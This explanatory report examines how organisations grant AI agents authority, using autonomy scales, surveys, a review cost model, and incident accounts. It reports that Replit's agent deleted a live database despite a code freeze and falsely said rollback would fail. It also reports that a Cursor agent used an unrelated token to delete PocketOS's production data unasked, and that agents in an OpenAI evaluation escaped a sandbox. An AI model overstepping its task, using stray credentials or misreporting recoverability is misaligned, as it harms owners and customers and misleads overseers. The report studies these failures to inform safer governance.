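# Giving AI agents authority beyond what their reliability, explainability and governance can support

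## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which on its own produces only text. Businesses use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, update databases and write software, and in many cases nobody approves each step. An agent's authority is everything its operator permits and technically enables it to do: the actions it can take, the data and systems it can reach, and the money it can spend.

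An organisation can give an agent more authority than it has grounds for, because it doesn't know how often the agent fails, can't work out why the agent acted as it did, or has nobody in a position to stop it. It can also withhold authority from an agent that would have done the work safely, which causes delays and uses staff time on approvals that find no problems. In both cases the organisation fails to match authority to evidence, but the second mistake is easier to overlook because it produces no incident.

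People in the field do not agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare two current definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which the language model directs its own process and choice of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents by their tools alone. That definition is more practical for deciding what authority to give an agent, because an organisation can list the agent's tools, whereas independence is a matter of degree.

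### How an answer becomes an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents use the same basic loop. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message.

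For example, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the complaint, and the model plans to find the order, check the returns policy and issue a refund. The model requests an order lookup. The result, which shows a £40 kettle that arrived last week, is added to the prompt, and the model requests a £40 refund. The payment system moves the money before the model writes to the customer.

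Suppose the lookup returned the wrong order, for a £400 coffee machine. The agent pays £400, whereas a chatbot would have told the customer something false, and somebody could have noticed before any money moved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agent products, says that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, while agents can cause it directly. The mistake also affects later steps, because each result goes back into the prompt and the model plans from it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, warns of compounding errors and recommends extensive testing in isolated environments.

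An agent's closing message is a poor guide to what it did. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed on the user's machine, and the closing message may be one line announcing that the work is complete. A supervisor who reads only the messages has not checked the code, which matters more.

Most agent actions are harmless or easy to undo. In its 2026 study, Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified each call separately, so the estimate cannot account for harm from a series of steps that each looked reversible.

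### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what an agent can achieve, and developers usually measure it as average success on a set of tasks. It is a bad proxy for how much damage an agent can do.

A company might run two AI agents. One uses the strongest model available to reconcile the accounts, finds errors that the auditors missed, and has read-only access to the ledger. The other uses a small, cheap model to sort support tickets, but has an administrator's credentials because the person who installed it found that quicker than working out which permissions it needed. The ledger agent would score higher on any benchmark, but the most harm it can do is to produce a wrong report or leak figures. The ticket agent is less capable but has more authority, because it can delete every customer account and could do so after misreading a single ticket.

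Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person's involvement. It can change while capability and authority stay fixed. The ledger agent could run all night with nobody watching. The ticket agent could wait for a person to approve each step, which would make its credentials less dangerous without removing any. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) draw the same distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, using "agency" for roughly what the tools allow. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs continuously in the background has low agency and high autonomy.

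Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, understand autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it on a scale adapted from one for self-driving cars, from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. A separate scale, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change with how consequential its surroundings are. Both scales are needed because equally autonomous agents can differ in efficacy. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game of Go, and Claude gets E.3. Agents that can only observe score zero for efficacy in every environment. That score understates the risk to a business, because a read-only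 agent can do a lot of harm by leaking a customer list, even though it changes nothing.

Security engineers treat surplus authority as a flaw in itself. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model software, attributes damaging actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, regardless of what made the model malfunction. The model might have fabricated a fact or followed an instruction that an attacker planted. In either case, the ticket agent can delete the accounts if it has administrator credentials. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that an agent receives only the access its task requires.

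An instruction in the prompt does not remove an agent's technical ability to act against it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. The assistant did not have permission in the ordinary sense, but it had the technical means. When what an agent is allowed to do differs from what it is technically able to do, the technical ability determines what can go wrong.

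### Two scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning and asks the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares a plan with the agent and can edit its work or take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes, and who may have no way to take control directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

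In May, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) published a four-level scale that ties each level to what the agent can access. Gartner sells advice on this subject, so its warnings about companies that govern agents badly call for some skepticism. The scale is less affected by this commercial interest, because readers can judge for themselves whether it sorts agents usefully.

| Gartner's level | What the agent can do | What people do | Main controls |
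| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Observe | Read defined data sources; only the person who asked sees the output | Use the output | Limited data access, user login, usage logs, basic testing |
| 2. Advise | Draft, recommend or propose actions, still with read-only access | Review every output and carry out any action themselves | Level 1 controls, plus accuracy tests and training in how far to rely on the agent |
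| 3. Act with approval | Write data, send communications, change configurations | Approve every action in advance | Security testing, approval workflows with audit trails, incident procedures |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act independently within defined limits | Review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, rapid rollback, automatic halts, a clear owner |

The levels of the two scales do not correspond, and their similar names can be confusing. Gartner's "observe" is its lowest level, where the agent only reads, while Feng's "observer" is the highest, where the person only watches. Approval also works differently, since Gartner's third level requires a person to approve every action, while Feng's approver sees only blockers and consequential decisions. An agent at Feng's level 4 may therefore take most of its actions at what Gartner would class as "act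 autonomously".

The rest of this report uses Gartner's four levels because they distinguish agents that can change something from agents that cannot, which is usually the first thing an organisation has to decide. However, an agent that can refund £20 and one that can rewrite the production database are both at level 4 if nobody approves their actions. A level therefore means little without a description of what the agent can access, and Gartner itself blames failures on organisations that confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access.

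The same product can operate at different levels. Staufer and colleagues applied Feng's scale to their 30 products and found chat assistants at levels 1 to 3, browser agents at 4 to 5, and agents on business platforms at 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval of actions by default, but a company can set up agents that start automatically and run without approval. Users do not always notice such shifts. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

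### What an agent needs besides capability

Moving an agent up a level requires evidence of its reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it performs under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure these four dimensions and treat them as independent of capability, so a modest agent can be more reliable within its range than a highly capable one. Agents with the same average accuracy can also differ in reliability. Suppose two refund agents each decide 90% of claims correctly. One always fails on gift-card orders, which the company can send to staff instead. The other fails on a random tenth of claims, so staff would have to check every one. The second agent would be unfit to pay refunds alone even if it kept perfect records and a manager watched it closely.

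Explainability is how well people can establish what an agent did, why, and what would have changed the outcome. They rely mainly on the trace, the record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, stated reasoning and effects during a task. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, while another six provided only summarised reasoning without details of tool calls. A refund agent could be almost always right and well supervised but still hard to explain. If a customer asks why it refused her claim and the log contains only the word "declined", staff can overturn the refusal, but they cannot tell whether the same fault affected anyone else.

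Governance maturity is an organisation's demonstrated ability to own, monitor, stop, correct and learn from an agent's actions. Because it belongs to the organisation, the same agent may be fit for autonomous work at one company and unfit at another. For example, a refund agent might have an excellent test record and full traces, but no manager, because the last one left and was not replaced. If the payment provider changes the format of its confirmations on a Friday evening, the agent could read each success as a failure, try again, and pay customers twice until Monday. The tests would still be sound for the operating conditions they covered, meaning the users, inputs, tools and environment, but a person has to notice when those conditions change. Stopping the agent may also be harder than a buyer expects. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products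 they surveyed, and no documented way for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, a company cannot stop one agent without stopping all of them. The survey relied on public information, so undocumented controls may exist, but a company can hardly practise using a control it does not know about.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents at the highest level of autonomy. They reviewed agent products and research, listed the values at stake, such as safety, privacy and efficiency, and asked how ceding control to agents affects each one. They found that several benefits grow with autonomy, but so do the risks, and that the safety risks are the most worrying. Their main argument is about guardrails. At lower levels of autonomy, developers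 control the code an agent can reach, so they can block actions such as communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create processes that its developers did not foresee and did not design guardrails for. Steps that each look safe can also cause harm in combination. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

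This is an analysis of values and foreseeable harms. It does not measure how often agents at each level go wrong, so it is better evidence that risk rises with autonomy than of how large the risk is. It also rules out fewer agents than the title suggests, because Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". A refund agent that acts alone under a £50 cap is outside that definition, although it is at Gartner's highest level.

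Feng and colleagues disagree, arguing that autonomy is a design decision and that developers can match it to the task whatever the agent's capability. They propose that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's level of autonomy. They concede that the risks of their fifth level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but think it could be useful where human intervention makes the result worse or where a closed environment contains the consequences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are well aligned and limited. Below full autonomy, they think oversight should strengthen as the agent's independence grows. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question because it sells agents, adds that autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together. It opposes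 rules that would require approval of every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily adding safety.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the limits hold. Designers can decide how much autonomy an agent has only while the agent cannot undo their limits, and Mitchell and colleagues drew their line at the point where it might. The refund agent's cap is fairly easy to secure because it can be built into the payment system, where the agent cannot change it. Limits on a coding agent are harder to secure. The sandbox that Bolin describes for Codex, which restricts file and network access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits, so a company that connects five of them has five more sets of limits to check.

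## Why organisations give agents too much authority

Organisations give agents too much authority for several reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others. There are detailed accounts of agents using access that nobody meant them to have, and usage data show that people supervise agents differently as they get used to them. It is plausible that competition pushes companies to deploy agents too early, but the evidence is mainly surveys and forecasts from firms that sell advice or security software. The most informative evidence comes from two incidents in which coding agents deleted live databases, because the people involved published their own accounts.

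### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where people create software by telling an AI agent what they want. He had worked with the agent for nine days, and Replit hosted both the app and its database of executives' contact details. These details come from a Fast Company article based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and quoted in a University of Alicante blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

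Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. It deleted the contents of the production database, which the live app used, anyway. Masad wrote on X, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the agent was "in development" when it did so. That means the agent could reach the live records from the part of the system where developers try things out.

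The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that covered database changes. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and given up on recoverable data.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's explanation, including a line in Tom's Hardware that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model will produce an explanation whenever asked, so the agent's account is poor evidence of what went wrong. Masad's description of the development agent reaching the production database is more useful because it identifies something an engineer can fix.

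That weekend, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases. This would have prevented the loss, because an agent working in development could not have reached the live data, however it interpreted its instructions. Replit also improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode, which lets users work with the agent without risking live code. Lemkin had wanted the freeze to provide this protection, but it was only an instruction.

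### How a coding agent deleted PocketOS's data

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. A coding agent deleted its production database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that the agent, from the coding tool Cursor and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

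The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. For this it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may use an account, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. Railway's servers carried out the agent's single deletion request without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed both the production data and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

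The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

He published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had already contacted lawyers and still thought the data might be permanently lost. The account is not wholly consistent, since he quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive on X and then complains that the chief executive has not responded publicly. Railway's version came soon afterwards from an employee who also had a company to defend. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all the data and that it keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own.

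Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's authority could have been limited. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project or environment, and says that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens he lists restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

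A token that could only edit domains would have stopped the deletion, as would storing the token where the agent could not read it. A delay before permanent deletion would have prevented the loss most dependably, because it works even when somebody has chosen the wrong token. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, a mechanism Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier technical post. But the API, which programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay there too.

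Later retellings are less reliable on these details. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but both first-hand accounts describe a Railway token. The difference matters for preventing a repeat because the fix depends on which company's credentials were too broad.

### Strong models and broad credentials

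Crane insists that PocketOS had not cut corners, since it was paying for the most expensive tier of what he calls the best model in the industry and had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. He says this to pre-empt the objection that he should have used a better model, but his defence also shows how naturally a customer expects a more capable model to behave safely. A stronger model may well make fewer mistakes, but this one still had a token that could delete everything.

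A good demonstration can mislead a buyer in much the same way. The seller picks a few typical tasks and the agent completes them. An agent that fails one task in ten will still complete five in a row 59% of the time, so most five-task demonstrations would look perfect. A demonstration also doesn't show what else the agent could do with its access. Channel Dive quotes Shiva Varma, an analyst at Gartner, as finding that many teams learn only when they scale up a tool or put it into production that it can do things it shouldn't. This is one analyst's impression, which fits the PocketOS case but doesn't measure how often companies give an agent more authority because it did well in a demonstration.

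There is better evidence that broad credentials are a cause, since the PocketOS agent could not have deleted the volume without one. Broad credentials are common because working out the minimum access a task needs takes time, while granting too much causes no problems until something goes wrong. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a Railway token gave it more access than the work required. Companies have mostly got away with this when human staff held the credentials, because an employee who has a powerful token for editing domains will probably use it for that, whereas an agent that hits an obstacle may try any credential it can read.

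Narrower access does not fully solve the problem, because technical limits can fail. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), a blog post from the data-security company Cyera, recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that agents in an internal evaluation had broken out of their sandbox, reached the open internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents ran on two of OpenAI's most capable models. For a more ordinary business agent, the more likely problem is that nobody set a limit.

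### Trust grows faster than evidence

Lemkin was still positive about Replit's agent the day before it deleted his data, according to Tom's Hardware. A user can't learn much about the risk of rare disasters from eight days without one. Suppose an agent causes serious damage in one session out of a thousand. A user has a 95% chance of seeing none in the first 50 sessions, and by then the agent will probably seem safe.

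The best data on how people's supervision changes with experience come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved none of the agent's actions individually (full auto-approval) in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping).

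Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is reasonable, but the study also contains reasons for caution. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people who never wanted these requests and eventually changed the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions however closely they watched. And people whose agent caused serious damage early on may have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

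The extra interruptions also do not show that users are catching dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons mostly concern getting the work done properly. At PocketOS, an interruption would have come in time only if somebody had been watching during those nine seconds and had understood the request.

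Trust seems to grow with use, but the study cannot show whether users trust the agent too much. That would require comparing how often damage occurred in auto-approved sessions and in sessions where people approved each step. Approving each step can also fail, because reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

### The case that agents could do more

Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from its data. It argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If better models had been the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. The smooth growth suggests that people were gradually using ability that existing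 models already had. Most turns remained short, with a median of about 45 seconds.

The second piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, even as the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these users worked for the company that makes the agent, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

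The third is an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Newer models have since passed that mark. But the estimate is for a 50% success rate, and most companies would not leave an agent that fails half the time unsupervised with a customer database. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure and its own are not directly comparable, because METR tests in idealised conditions where mistakes have no real consequences.

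The study also looked at how customers use Claude in their own agents. In the sample of 998,481 tool calls that produced the 0.8% estimate for irreversible actions, 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because manual checks showed that its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. The classifier found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test an agent's work before they release it. Anthropic doubts that trust will grow as quickly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the work takes more effort.

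Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in finding that they are underused. The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar argument, and both companies also sell AI. Still, the claim may be right. The two deletions do not refute it, because the study covers a very large number of ordinary actions, most of which went unremarked. But averages are a poor guide to rare and serious failures, and the request that deleted PocketOS's data would have been a single tool call.

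Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating autonomy and authority as the same thing. Anthropic's evidence concerns autonomy, or how long an agent can usefully work without help, while the damage at Replit and PocketOS resulted from the agents' authority, or what they could reach. If the PocketOS agent had been confined to staging, it could have run unattended all night and destroyed only test data. Companies may therefore be giving many agents too little autonomy and too much authority. If so, making people approve every step would restrict the agents' autonomy when the problem is their authority.

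### Competition, savings and blanket policies

Commercial pressure is the explanation people give most readily, but the evidence for it is indirect. In November 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that AI-driven competitive displacement had entered the top five emerging risks in its quarterly survey of enterprises. An executive who fears falling behind rivals has a reason to deploy an agent before testing is finished, but the survey shows only that enterprises are worried, not that they deploy agents early as a result. Crane criticises suppliers in particular, arguing that the industry builds ways to connect agents faster than it builds protections. He notes that Railway was promoting a new way to connect agents to its platform the day before his data disappeared. He was writing as an angry customer, but the missing delay in Railway's API supports his argument.

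Cost savings work in a similar way. A company saves on wages from the first month but may not pay for a rare failure until years later. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the workers they had replaced with AI, often at higher cost. If the forecast is right, some companies will have handed over work before they knew whether AI could do it, although Gartner blames poor workforce planning in general, not failures by agents. Savings can also increase the risk more directly, because the people a company dismisses are often the ones who could have checked the agent's work or taken it back. In *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions*, Davison (2026) quotes Gartner analyst Nathan Hill, who warns that companies find it harder to switch agents off as they come to depend on them.

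However, in October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* on a survey by Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring software. The survey found that most companies would like their IT operations to run themselves, but 77% are reluctant to let AI act without a person's prior approval. If executives were simply racing to automate, that figure should be much lower. But managers who express reluctance in a survey can still approve a deployment.

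Gartner mostly blames a different habit, applying one policy to every agent. In its view, companies either lock agents down or trust them fully, and each setting is wrong for some agents. A policy loose enough for an assistant that summarises documents gives too much freedom to one that changes customer records. But a policy strict enough for the second agent can also lead to excessive authority, because it slows down the first, and employees who get tired of waiting may build their own unsupervised agents.

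Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after incidents in production. Gartner gave no method for the prediction, so the 40% figure carries little weight. Channel Dive left out demotion and reported that 40% of companies will decommission agents, which sounds much worse. Demoting an agent might only mean that a person has to approve its refunds again, which could be the right decision for a company that has just learned that its agent makes mistakes.

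### What surveys and incident counts can support

Several surveys have found that trouble with agents is widespread. Davison reports one by Gartner, and *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers another by the security company Trellix. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the analyst firm EMA. Claw Times covers a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the security company Token Security. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) contains an AI-generated summary of an older survey by the identity-security company SailPoint.

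| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Share | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, June to July 2026 | 298 infrastructure and operations leaders in the US and UK | At least one agent-related incident in 12 months | 95% | Davison |
| Trellix, 2026 | 600 chief information security officers | Insider risk from AI agents | 95% | Pogorelec |
| SailPoint, 2025 | Companies using agents | Unexpected behaviour by agents | 80% | OECD |
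| EMA, 2026 | Enterprises | Agents acting beyond their intended scope | 65% | Mascellino |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, 2026 | Organisations | At least one cybersecurity incident caused by agents in 12 months | 65% | Claw Times |

The figures vary partly because the surveys asked different questions. "Unexpected behaviour" could include a badly formatted email, whereas a cybersecurity incident is usually more serious. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 61% reported data exposure among the consequences and 35% reported financial losses. Most of the sponsors sell products or advice for controlling agents, so they have a reason to ask broad questions.

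Even a neutral survey of this kind could not show how often agents fail, because it counts companies rather than actions. A company whose agents take 300,000 actions a year and cause one incident per 100,000 has about a 95% chance of at least one incident. A company whose agent takes only 30 actions a year and gets one in ten wrong has about the same chance. Both would give Gartner the same answer, though the first has very dependable agents and the second should probably switch its agent off.

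The surveys are more useful as evidence of how confident organisations are. In Gartner's survey, 70% of the leaders believed their agents were operating within safe boundaries, although 95% of organisations had faced an incident. Both could be true if most of the incidents were trivial. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% expressed high confidence in their visibility, while 65% had suffered an incident. Many organisations seem not to treat an incident as a reason to doubt their controls, which would help explain why agents keep so much authority after things go wrong.

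Collections of incidents have a related limitation, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they attempted. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* examined more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage to organisations between September 2023 and May 2026. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them. (In a post on the developer site DEV, Cyera describes the 188 as the cases that "hit production", which is not the same thing.) Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian for this problem, but its commercial interest is a smaller difficulty than the missing totals for agents and tasks.

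Of roughly 7,200 reports, 188 (2.6%) fell into this category. That percentage doesn't measure the share of tasks that fail. The reports came from GitHub issues, news stories, developer threads, research papers and incident databases, so they over-represent people who discuss their software problems in public. A bank whose agent paid the wrong supplier has good reason not to disclose it, and people don't file reports about agents that worked correctly. If the number of cases doubles next year, the cause could be worse agents, more agents or more interest from journalists.

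Such a collection of incidents can still show that a kind of failure happens and suggest what to look for. NHI Mgmt Group, which specialises in the identities and credentials of software, notes that Cyera classed 59 incidents under access control, guardrail bypass and privilege escalation, which supports the view that PocketOS's token problem was not an isolated case. To estimate how likely its own agent is to fail in the same way, a company would have to count all the tasks the agent attempts as well as the ones that go wrong.

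## Describing the decision before handing it over

Nobody can say whether an agent is safe enough to "run customer service", because customer service involves many decisions with very different consequences. An airline's agent might be fit to tell passengers their baggage allowance unsupervised, but unfit to cancel their flights even with supervision. The airline needs to split the job into separate decisions and describe each one before it looks at test results.

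### An inventory of decisions

A decision needs its own entry if a mistake would cost a different amount, harm different people or be harder to undo than a mistake in other decisions. Each entry records the action, the systems it affects, how often the agent would take it, the largest loss one error could cause, who would bear that loss, whether anyone could reverse the error, and how soon somebody would notice it. The figures below are for an imaginary airline.

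| | State a fare rule | Refund a baggage fee | Refund a ticket | Cancel a booking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems reached | Fare rules, website chat | Bookings, payments | Bookings, payments | Bookings |
| Times per day | 4,000 | 300 | 40 | 25 |
| Largest loss from one error | A fare the customer would not have paid | $60 | $2,000 | A missed trip and a new ticket |
| Who bears it | The customer, unless she claims it back | The airline if it overpays, the customer if it wrongly refuses | The airline if it overpays, the customer if it wrongly refuses | The passenger |
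| Reversible? | Not once she has flown | Usually | Sometimes | Only until the airline resells the seat |
| When somebody would notice | Weeks later, when she claims | At the monthly accounts check | Within days | Possibly at the airport |

Stating a fare rule is riskier than it looks, even though it changes no records. It happens the most often of the four, and a customer may spend money relying on a wrong answer long before anyone at the airline finds out.

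The last two rows have to be read together, because an action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices it in time. The 48-hour delay Railway now applies to deletions would have given PocketOS plenty of time, because it discovered its loss quickly. But if an agent deletes a little-used archive on a Friday evening, the delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.

An inventory also gives a rough ceiling on the damage from a fault that affects every case. If the airline's agent started giving refunds to people who weren't entitled to them, and nobody noticed for three days, the loss could reach 40 refunds a day × $2,000 × 3 days, or $240,000. The airline can reduce that figure by limiting the amount per refund, the number per day or the time before somebody checks.

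### What the credentials allow

The table covers only the work the airline means to hand over, but the agent's credentials probably allow much more. A login that can cancel one passenger's booking can usually cancel anyone's, and the payment credential may allow payments to suppliers as well as customers.

To find these extra powers, somebody has to list every credential the agent can read, including any in files unrelated to its task, and establish what each one permits. Asking colleagues what a credential is for isn't enough. At PocketOS, they would have said the token was for web domains. The supplier's documentation is more reliable, and trying the credential on a test copy of the system is better still. Each power the job doesn't need then gets its own entry, with the largest loss it could cause, until someone removes that power.

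Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's. The description should cover which tools and targets the agent may use, what it must never do, when it should stop or ask for help, what it must verify, and which actions need a person's confirmation. But they would still restrict its access as if it were an "untrusted service account", a software login that isn't assumed to behave well. The written rules have to become permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

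Agents that delegate work to other agents need extra care, because a permission can change as one agent summarises it for the next. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which unauthorised actions became more common as the chain of delegation grew, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. They advise checking every consequential action against the original authorisation.

### When human review pays for itself

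Once the entries exist, the company can work out which actions are worth having a person check. Let *p* be the share of actions the agent gets wrong, *L* the average loss from an error, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *d* the share of errors a reviewer detects before they take effect.

Without review, the expected loss per action is *pL*. With review, the company pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review is cheaper when

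*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *pdL* > *c*.

The break-even error rate is therefore *c*/(*dL*). Suppose a review costs $2 and catches 70% of errors. If each error costs $60, review pays only when the agent gets more than about 4.8% of cases wrong. If each error costs $2,000, review pays when the error rate is above about 0.14%.

Suppose the airline's agent gets 1% of both kinds of refund wrong, and each error loses the full $60 or $2,000. Checking a baggage refund costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of 42 cents, so checking all 300 costs $474 a day more than it saves. Checking a ticket refund prevents an expected loss of $14, so checking all 40 saves $480 a day after paying for the reviews. Reviewing every refund would therefore save only $6 a day, compared with $480 for reviewing only the ticket refunds.

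The airline could also review only the baggage refunds that look doubtful. If 6% of the refunds in that group were wrong, each review would prevent an expected loss of $2.52, which is more than the $2 it costs. This works only if the agent or some other check can identify the doubtful cases.

Both break-even rates depend on the catch rate, which is often a guess. If reviewers catch only 35% of errors, both rates double. Reviewers also block some correct actions. If they wrongly stop 1% of valid refunds, and each mistake costs $50 in complaints and staff time, the effective cost of a review rises from $2 to about $2.50. Review also delays refunds, which matters most to customers who need the money.

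### Losses that need a fixed limit

The expected-cost rule works well for frequent, modest losses that the company itself bears. It can fail badly for other losses, partly because *L* is an average. Pan and colleagues similarly calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, but warn that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

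Suppose 999 errors in every 1,000 cost $60 each and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $1,060, which lowers the break-even error rate from 4.8% to 0.27%. But a company that examined 100 errors would have a 90% chance of finding only the $60 kind and concluding that review was a waste of money. Even a company that knew the true average might not survive the million-dollar error. A cap on each payment prevents that error, and nobody has to estimate how likely it is.

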